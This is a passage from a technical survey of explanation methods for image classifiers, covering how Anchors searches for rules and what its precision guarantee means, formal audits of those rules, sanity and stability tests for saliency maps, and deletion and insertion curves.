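Fifteen superpixels allow 32,768 rules, too many to test one by one. Anchors starts with the empty rule and adds one superpixel at a time. In the example, it first compares {head}, {body} and {grass}. It estimates the precision of each rule by sampling altered pictures that satisfy it and counting how often the classifier still predicts "dog".

To avoid wasting queries on poor candidates, Anchors treats the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each rule is a machine, and each altered picture is a play that returns 1 if the label stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval around every rule's estimated precision. In each round, it tests one new picture for the rule with the highest estimate (the leader) and one for the other rule with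 the highest upper limit (the rival). It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

In the example, the search soon eliminates {grass}, because only a quarter of its pictures keep the label. {head} and {body} have exactly the same precision, so no number of queries could separate them, but the tolerance ε lets the search stop anyway.

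Before accepting a rule, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. This is the basis of the method's guarantee:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With the paper's settings, a rule with a precision below 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of passing because of unlucky sampling. Even a rule that meets the threshold can fail on one altered picture in twenty. As a rough guide to how many pictures are needed, the classifier would have to label 59 in a row "dog" to support a precision of 0.95 with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the true precision is very close to the threshold, the test can need far more pictures.

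Adding only the best superpixel at each step can miss the best rule, because that rule may not include the superpixel that does best alone. Anchors therefore uses beam search, which keeps several rules (ten in the paper) at every step and extends each of them. It discards any rule whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, since adding superpixels cannot raise coverage. The search always ends, because a rule that includes every superpixel reproduces the original photograph and has a precision of 1. This guarantees only precision, and the search may miss a rule with higher coverage.

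### A guarantee about artificial pictures

For a table of people's incomes, Anchors can fill the columns outside the rule with values from real people. It has no similar source of realistic replacements for part of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept the superpixels in the rule and laid another picture over the rest.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' main image example, Inception-V3 labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several parts of the dog. They show altered pictures in which those parts appear underwater, in the sky or on a human body, and the network still gives "beagle" a probability above 90%. They conclude that legs and a plausible setting matter less to the prediction than people would expect. This is a real finding about the classifier, but they chose to show pictures on which the label stayed the same, and those on which it changed might have been just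 as informative.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" calls this distribution of artificial images "quite unrealistic" and warns against using it to compare explanations across images. The precision guarantee holds only for these artificial images. A precision of 0.97 means that the network keeps its label in 97% of the artificial images that contain the anchor's features. It doesn't estimate how often the network would recognise real beagles with those features.

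Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already used this kind of fill on a picture of a zebra in *Nothing Else Matters*, the workshop paper that preceded Anchors. They found that neither four legs nor a head was necessary for Inception to predict "zebra". They admitted that the filled pictures "look nothing like real images" but argued that they make for more robust explanations than grey or dark patches. A grey patch removes evidence for the zebra, while another photograph also adds evidence for something else, so it is a stricter test of a rule. They did not measure the difference on images.

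Other methods try to make the altered images more natural. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tests a version of LIME that fills the hidden patches with photorealistic content. LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a decision tree to the classifier's behaviour near one input and extracts a rule from it. Their version for images, ABELE, generates the altered images with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The results can look more like photographs than collages do, but the explanation then also depends on how well the autoencoder generates images.

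### Choosing the fill, the segmentation and the threshold

Alibi, an open-source library that implements the Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues, can cover a superpixel with another picture or with the superpixel's own average colour. The second option removes texture but keeps the average colour. If a classifier responds to the green of a lawn, filling the grass with its average green leaves that green visible, so the rule can leave out the grass even though the prediction depends on it.

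The fraction of superpixels that the software replaces matters just as much. The original paper covers everything outside the rule, but Alibi has a setting for the fraction to replace, which is 0.5 in its documentation's example. Suppose a dog fills six superpixels and the classifier says "dog" as long as any one of them is visible. If each has an even chance of staying, all six disappear in only one picture out of 64. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.98, and Anchors returns it. According to the documentation, an empty rule suggests that no particular set of features is necessary for the prediction, but here covering the whole dog would change the answer every time.

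**Segmentation.** A rule can only include patches that the segmentation program produces. It also can't describe a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME can't use superpixels to explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and the same limit applies to Anchors.

The best measurements of how much segmentation matters come from LIME, which shares this step with Anchors. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same scanned pages and compared how it ranked the regions. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with Quickshift, the segmentation program used in the Anchors paper. It was 0.79 with SLIC, another common program, 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text, and 0.98 with a plain grid of four by four rectangles. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes Quickshift as LIME's default.

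Telnoff and colleagues recommend regions that match the structure of a document, but the plain grid, which ignores that structure, gave the most consistent results. When they kept the text boxes and cut the background into smaller and smaller pieces, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Fewer regions need fewer samples, which may explain much of the improvement, but larger regions locate the evidence less precisely.

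*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes the ranking tool ReX, which starts from many random partitions of the image, for instance twenty, and averages the importance values so that the result does not rely on a single segmentation. With Anchors, one can at least repeat the search with a second segmentation and check whether the rule covers roughly the same part of the image.

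**Threshold and confidence.** Raising τ generally produces longer rules and requires more queries. A report of an anchor should give δ as well as τ. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.6 and describe this as the default of the Anchors method, but the original paper used a δ of 0.05. If δ has its original meaning in *MAnchors*, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 0.4.

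### Signs of trouble

A very long rule often means that the prediction was close to changing. In an example from the Anchors paper that uses tabular personal data, a model gives a man a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. The anchor has to include nine of his twelve attributes, including his country, age, race and occupation. It correctly shows that almost any change would alter the prediction, but gives little insight into why the model made it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. For an image, the equivalent is an anchor that covers most of the photograph.

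Repeated runs can also return different rules for the same input. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports an average of seven different rules per person on Compas, a table of criminal defendants, with the inputs unchanged. The average was ten with slight random noise, too weak to alter the prediction. These results are for tables, and the paper promotes a competing method. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out that several rules may qualify when a prediction is easy, and that the official software then picks one at random. This can happen with images too, because photographs often have several sufficient sets of superpixels, as *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) notes. Two different rules can therefore both be correct.

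Anchor searches are often slow. Ribeiro and colleagues reported times from a few seconds to a few minutes, while Yu and colleagues say that some settings take several hours per input. To save time, their system, MAnchors, stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8 for each input that it explains from scratch. When it receives a similar photograph, it replaces each superpixel in the stored rule with the most similar one in the new photograph, then continues the normal search from there.

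This cut the average time from 61 to 32 seconds for the classifier YOLOv8 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It cut the time much more for the language model Llama on movie reviews, from 513 to 59 seconds, but the rules also grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average. Yu and colleagues confirm precision by sampling, as Anchors does, so a poor starting point should produce a longer rule rather than a false one. But the rule for a photograph may depend on which photographs the system explained before it.

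### What the user study tested

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tabular data, one on income and one on whether people released from prison would be rearrested. In the other two, a model answered questions about a picture, and the explanations marked words in the question while the picture stayed the same. The study did not include image classifiers or explanations that highlighted superpixels.

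The participants tried to predict the model's output on new cases and could answer "I don't know". In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of their predictions that were right, and the second is the percentage of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 |
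| Rearrest | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Participants also made predictions faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 9 to 29 seconds with one LIME explanation. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

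People with an anchor were more precise partly because they made fewer predictions. Multiplying precision by the share of cases predicted on the income task suggests that people with LIME predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while people with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Anchors were clearly better for anyone who wants to avoid confident mistakes. With two explanations, anchors led to slightly lower precision than LIME on the income task (87.4% against 89.9%) but much higher precision on the rearrest task (95.8% against 72.9%).

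Anchors may not have the same benefit for images. A person can see exactly which other people a rule such as "never married and no capital gains" applies to. But an anchor made of superpixels applies only to altered versions of one photograph, so a person who wants to predict the label of the next photograph has to guess what the patches have in common with it.

### Checking the rules on text and tables

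With simple models, researchers can check a rule against how the model is known to work. Lopardo and colleagues studied linear text classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and choose the label by the sign of the total. They analysed an idealised version of Anchors that tries every possible rule and uses an approximation of precision. Under some assumptions about the weights, they proved that it selects only words that favour the predicted label, starting with the most influential. In tests on three sets of reviews, the official software's results mostly matched the proof, though less closely when the prediction was easy. The proof rules out a basic failure, selecting words that don't favour the prediction, but it doesn't carry over to image networks, where the effect of one patch depends on the others.

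Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested rules more strictly. They studied boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on tabular data. They translated each model into logical formulas and used an automated solver to check whether any possible input could satisfy the rule and still get a different label. If the solver finds none, the rule is provably sufficient for the label.

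In one example, a tiny model sorts animals into classes. It labels a pit viper "reptile", and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it "amphibian". The rule leaves out the two features that matter here. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score to 0.0079, and no venom, which lowers its reptile score to −0.0445. A provably sufficient rule for the pit viper is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

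To find such a rule, their program starts with every feature of the input and tries to remove them one at a time. If the solver proves that the label cannot change when the rule leaves out a feature, the program drops that feature. Otherwise, it keeps it. Anchors instead adds features until the rule holds often enough on a sample of altered inputs.

The table gives the percentage of rules for which the solver found a counterexample, and the average number of features in the rules.

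| Dataset | Anchors, % refuted | LIME, % refuted | Anchors, average size | Provable rule, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4 | 94.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 84.4 | 71.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 85.3 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures do not contradict the guarantee in the Anchors paper, which is that the label will stay the same in 95% of sampled cases. A rule fails the audit if it has a single counterexample, even one with a combination of features that no real person has. The comparison with LIME is also uneven, because Ignatiev and colleagues set the number of features LIME used based on the size of a provable rule, and longer rules are harder to refute.

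The dispute is partly about the word "sufficient". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes literally the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that changes to the other features "do not matter", and tests it. Their formal definition is weaker, since it allows exceptions. A few exceptions may be acceptable to someone who only needs a rule that usually works. But the audit shows that, on four of the five datasets, it is usually wrong to read an anchor as proof that nothing else in the input could change the decision.

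### Provable explanations for images

The same approach works on image networks if the question is narrower. Researchers usually allow each pixel outside the chosen set to change by at most a small amount ε, rather than by any amount. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in the Anchors search.) In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a set of pixels is sufficient if no such change can alter the label, and minimal if removing any single pixel would make it insufficient. *FAME* (2026) builds on a similar definition.

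A program called a verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, so the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but that verifiers have improved rapidly.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show how large a network the approach can now handle. Their largest has about 230,000 activations, the units that make verification hard, and came from earlier work that trained it to be robust to small changes. They tested it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs 32 pixels wide. A standard provable explanation took about 4 hours per digit and 7 hours per photograph, averaged over three images of each kind.

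The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier had not found a label-changing example for any of these pixels, and each was included only because the verifier could not prove within a minute that it was safe to leave out. The paper therefore proposes a relaxed kind of explanation that separates pixels with a known counterexample from those the verifier could not settle. Computing one took 1.2 hours per digit and 1.8 hours per photograph. The average digit explanation had 457 pixels, 207 of them with known counterexamples.

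Even a finished proof would cover smaller changes than those Anchors samples. In these experiments, a pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white on the digits, and by about 6% on the photographs. Replacing a lawn with another picture changes its pixels by far more, so the proof would not show whether the classifier still predicts "dog" without the grass. Anchors tests changes this large, but only on a sample of them.

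The result may also be hard to interpret. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) questions how much anyone can learn from a provably sufficient set of scattered pixels. It applies the proof to networks that classify images by comparing image parts with learned examples, so the explanation can refer to those examples rather than to pixels.

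## Testing whether a highlight depends on the model and stays stable

A saliency map can explain a classifier only if a different classifier would have produced a different map. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this requirement into two randomisation tests, often called sanity checks. Stability tests check that the map hardly changes when the picture changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Both kinds of test are easy to run because they don't require knowing the correct map.

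### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight test destroys what a trained network has learned, one layer at a time.

1. Make a map for one class on the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and make the map for the same class again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

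The label test compares a network's maps with those from a second network of the same design, trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network can memorise its training images but learns nothing that helps with new ones. If the two networks give similar maps, the maps do not reflect what the first network learned about the classes.

Testers usually compare maps by rank correlation and by the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM slides a small window over both maps, A and B, and scores each position as

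SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here μ is the average inside the window, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. For the label test, they trained the small networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps still showed the object's outlines after the network's learned weights had been randomized.

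### Why an untrained network can draw a convincing outline

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data or classifier, but its output can look very much like a saliency map. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will easily take it for the reason the classifier chose that label.

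A tiny untrained network shows how such outlines can arise. Suppose each unit takes two neighbouring pixels, multiplies the left one by 2 and the right one by −1, adds the results, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The score is the sum of the units' outputs. On a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, every unit is active except the one that straddles the jump from 1 to 5. The gradients of the score at the six inner pixels are 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1, so they differ from 1 only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

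Another reason integrated gradients produces outlines is that it multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, this difference is zero outside the digit, so even random gradients give a map in the shape of the digit.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on an Inception network. The multiplication nearly doubled the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. However, the rank correlation dropped to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, with or without the multiplication. Integrated gradients therefore fails the test when similarity is measured by SSIM but passes when it is measured by rank correlation. The paper checked only ten images, but the mechanism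 follows from the formula.

They recommend comparing the map with and without the multiplier. The comparison is useful, but the multiplier also makes the contributions add up to the change in the network's output, so a map without it measures something different.

### What the tests can get wrong

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should depend on the weights but object to using the similarity scores to rank methods.

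Part of their argument is that the test favors noisy maps. If two maps are unrelated random noise, their covariance is about zero, which makes the second fraction in the SSIM formula nearly zero too. A program that ignores the classifier and outputs fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks partly behave like noise, which gives plain gradient maps an advantage over smoother ones.

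Binder and colleagues also object to the order of randomisation. The test starts at the output and works down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, no network built on top of them can depend on it, and a faithful map should give that pixel little importance both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest, features such as a lake's surface and the grass stayed unimportant in the maps.

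The regions that excite the lower layers most will also usually stay prominent when the layers above them are randomized. This follows from a result that Binder and colleagues prove about a single unit with random weights, which receives input from two equally large groups of cells, one at least ten times as active as the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, their formula gives the weak group at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

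ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should hardly change either, because the output has hardly changed.

These objections matter in practice because the randomisation test can contradict other tests. Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, despite its poor randomisation score. Tests that use altered photographs also have problems, but the disagreement is a good reason not to choose a method by its randomisation score alone.

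### When the object fills the picture

A trained network and an untrained one may also give similar maps because the image contains only one thing to highlight. Each MNIST image shows a single digit on an empty background, so both maps will mark the digit, which is probably correct for the trained network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the correct region is known and covers only part of the image.

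In one task, they deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other, and both differed from the map for a random network.

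They then placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from a fixed group of five classes. The network was right about 77% of the time. In their example, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both photographs in one with random weights.

These examples refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, though Yona and Greenfeld mostly show individual maps and do not measure how often the method succeeds. The examples also don't show that the method is reliable for an ordinary photograph of one large bird. If a network with random weights gives the same outline as the trained network, the outline may still be correct, but it is not evidence of what the trained network uses.

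### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the weight test in two ways. In one version, they average the maps from 50 copies of the image with slight random noise before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. They also randomise from the input end upwards, so the lower layers lose their trained weights first.

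Averaging made the gradient maps of the trained and randomised networks much more alike, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. Some of the apparent advantage of gradients was therefore noise. But noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, since averaging reduced the largest difference between any two only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

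Their other version makes no direct comparison between maps. It sorts the values in each map into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise after full randomisation:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained.

A random network should give a less orderly map, so a higher score is better. This version ranks guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 result. But binning discards the positions of the values, so if a highlight moved from the dog to the grass without changing shape, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero.

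Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave consistent results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 settings. In every setting, at least one of the repaired versions scored higher, but the highest score was 0.74 and many of the differences were within the margin of error. In a few settings, the entropy version ranked Grad-CAM slightly below a map of random values.

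Researchers now use the tests more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlations after full randomisation but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. It still uses SSIM, however, and randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged.

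### Running the test and reading the result

The weight test should randomise every layer, use several random draws, and keep the signs of the values if the method produces them. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passed once the testers stopped taking absolute values. They also prefer to divide each map by its root mean square, because rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 lets a single extreme value determine the scale.

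Two controls make the numbers easier to interpret. An edge detector gives the same picture for the trained and random networks, so it marks the failing end of the scale, and random noise marks the passing end. Grad-CAM maps also need to be checked for blanks, because clipping negative values to zero on a random network may leave no ranking to compare.

If a map clearly passes the randomisation test, the model's weights affect it, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. Grad-CAM passes, but it highlighted the part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG-16 could not use. In a 2026 study of radiographs, maps that passed the randomisation test did not flag the classifier's errors.

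Methods can also be designed to pass such tests. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and let the maps compete for each pixel, a simple step that helps existing methods pass. This may improve the maps by removing outlines common to all classes, but passing a test is weaker evidence of a method's reliability when the method was designed to pass it.

A failed test needs investigation before anyone rejects the method. The map may reproduce the image, the randomised network may still resemble the original, or the object may be the only thing in the picture. Repeating the test on pictures with two objects, as Yona and Greenfeld did, helps distinguish between these explanations.

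### Changing the image slightly

Stability tests leave the network alone and alter the image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, describe the following procedure.

1. Alter the image in a way that might happen in normal use. They rotate it by 15 degrees, shift it by 20 pixels, brighten it by half, add random noise, or compress it heavily as a JPEG.
2. Run the classifier on both versions and discard the pair if the predicted class has changed.
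3. Make a map for each version and compare the two by SSIM, by rank correlation, and by the overlap between their 100 highest values.

Discarding pairs whose top class changed matters because a map for "husky" should differ from a map for "malamute". Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some conditions would have compared maps for different classes. However, the filter checks only whether the top class is the same, so it would keep a pair in which that class's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.30. Recording the class score for both versions would reveal such cases.

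Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four methods on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The classifiers were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. One method, GradientSHAP, is related to integrated gradients but samples points at random instead of following a single path. The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over all four networks and the pairs the filter kept.

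| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The overlap is the number of values in both top hundreds divided by the number in at least one. The rank correlations here are on the usual scale, where 0 means no relation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use a scale where 0.5 means no relation, so their figure of 0.60 for integrated gradients corresponds to only 0.21 on the usual scale.

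The four methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets, and Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. This helps anyone who needs similar images to give similar maps. Much of the advantage probably comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, often only 7 by 7 cells, which averages away small changes. Even so, an overlap of 0.31 means that only about half of the 100 highest values stayed in the top 100.

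The results for individual alterations are less reliable. The scoring compares the maps pixel by pixel without first realigning them. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the highlight moves with it, the highlight is still correct, but the method gets a lower score. Scoring may therefore partly explain why rotation and shifting appear to disturb maps more than noise or brightness changes do (combined scores of 0.50 and 0.56).

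The share of pairs that survived the filter is also uncertain. One table gives averages of 34.5% for noise, 30.9% for rotation, and 1% or less for shifting, brightening and compression. Another gives an average of 63.3% on ImageNet, but even the highest values in the first table would put that average at no more than about 41%. The networks were also not trained on CIFAR-10 or COCO, which makes their predictions there unusually fragile. The 99% figure is a good reason to filter, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained classifier changes its answer.

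The choice of similarity measure can also change the ranking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten methods on three sets of medical images with lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise. Some methods kept the highlight in roughly the same place, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. The position is likely to matter more to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy.

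A stable map can still be wrong, since a program that always highlights the centre of the picture would get a perfect stability score. For methods that sample at random, such as LIME, the tester should first repeat the explanation on the unaltered image, because some of the instability may come from the sampling rather than the alteration. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that models can also be altered so that their maps mislead.

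### Making maps more stable

SmoothGrad, the simplest remedy, adds slight random noise to the image many times, makes a map for each copy, and averages the maps. It needs no retraining, but its computing time grows with the number of copies. It may have another drawback, since Hedström and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies made gradient maps from trained and random networks harder to tell apart.

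Another approach is to change the classifier. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, first analyse a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth function. Its gradient map is H′(w·x)w. If the image changes from x to x′, the change in the map is at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

H″ measures how quickly the slope of H changes, so maps are stable when the score has little curvature, at least in this simple model. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental.

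Bhusal and colleagues combine two techniques to make the network smoother. The first is adversarial training, which searches for the tiny change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The second is a block added after the network's first stage that blurs the feature maps, mixes them using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps.

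One study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Adversarial training made the saliency maps more stable when noise was added to the images, and blurring improved this further. The maps also concentrated on fewer pixels, but classification accuracy fell considerably.

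| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

On ImageNette, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 33.4%. But the networks resisted deliberate attacks much better on the first two datasets, where accuracy under attack rose from below 10% to 67% and 54%. On ImageNette, accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 13.5%.

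Stability did not improve by every measure either. Bhusal and colleagues also compared the change in the map with the change in the class scores, since a map should change little when the scores barely change. By this measure, adversarial training made both plain gradients and integrated gradients less stable on all three datasets. Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but in their main results, the maps were still less stable in all six comparisons than those from ordinary training.

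Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience then each rated plain gradient maps from the three versions of the network for 20 images. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and didn't know which version had produced each map. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with added blurring. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the blurred version's map the easiest to understand.

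The ratings measure plausibility. The students preferred cleaner maps, but they also reported more trust in classifications from networks that make about twice as many mistakes on these two datasets. Anyone who deploys such a network should therefore show its accuracy along with its maps. The remedy also doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different one. Bhusal and colleagues did not test the remedy on vision transformers or on methods such as LIME that alter the image.

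### Equivalent tests for Anchors

The randomisation tests were designed for maps that score every pixel. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, found the label test reported only for explanations that score features, but says it could extend to other kinds given a suitable measure of similarity. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* does not include Anchors either. The closest evidence comes from tabular data, where repeated runs and slight noise gave different rules for the same person.

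For the weight test, one could keep the superpixels fixed, run Anchors on the trained network and on a fully randomised one, and measure how much of the image the two rules share. The result would need careful interpretation, because a random network may give nearly every image the same label, and Anchors would then correctly return the empty rule. Anchors would probably pass easily, since it chooses its rules from the classifier's predictions. But the superpixels would still follow the edges in the photograph whichever network is used, so a viewer may find a rule convincing just because its patches have neat outlines.

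To test stability, the tester would alter the photograph slightly, check that the label is unchanged, and move the superpixel borders along with any shift or rotation. A new search might return {head} instead of {body}, but that alone is not a failure, because both rules may be sufficient. Re-estimating the original rule's precision on the altered photograph is more informative. If the precision of {body} fell from 0.97 to 0.60 after a slight change in brightness, the rule would hold only for a very narrow range of pictures. Repeating the search on the unaltered photograph would show how much the rules vary through sampling alone.

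## Measuring whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the model uses

A saliency map can depend on the model's weights and stay stable under small changes to the image, but still highlight pixels the model doesn't use. To test for this, researchers either remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the prediction changes, or design a task so that they know which pixels the model uses and check whether the map highlights them.

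### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes patches from a photograph one by one, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the class probability after each step. If the highest-ranked patches are the ones the model uses, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the patches in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in 2018 with RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and gives more weight to the parts that are visible when the class probability is high.

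Suppose a tester divides a photograph of a dog into three patches and removes them, first in the order the saliency map ranks them and then in a random order.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The area under each curve is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring values. For the map's order this is (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15)/3 = 0.40. The two curves have the same first value and the same last value because the full photograph and the blank image don't depend on the order.

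An area of 0.40 is hard to interpret without the 0.63 for a random order. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares the two orders for networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. For the convolutional network DenseNet121, removing pixels in the heat map's order gave an area of 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 for a random order. The heat maps for a small vision transformer came from attention rollout, which combines attention values across layers. Their area was 0.221, against 0.480 for a random order, so they clearly highlighted pixels that the network relied on.

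The area depends only on how the map ranks the patches. A map with one very bright spot and a map with nearly uniform brightness get the same result if they rank the patches in the same order, although a viewer would interpret them very differently.

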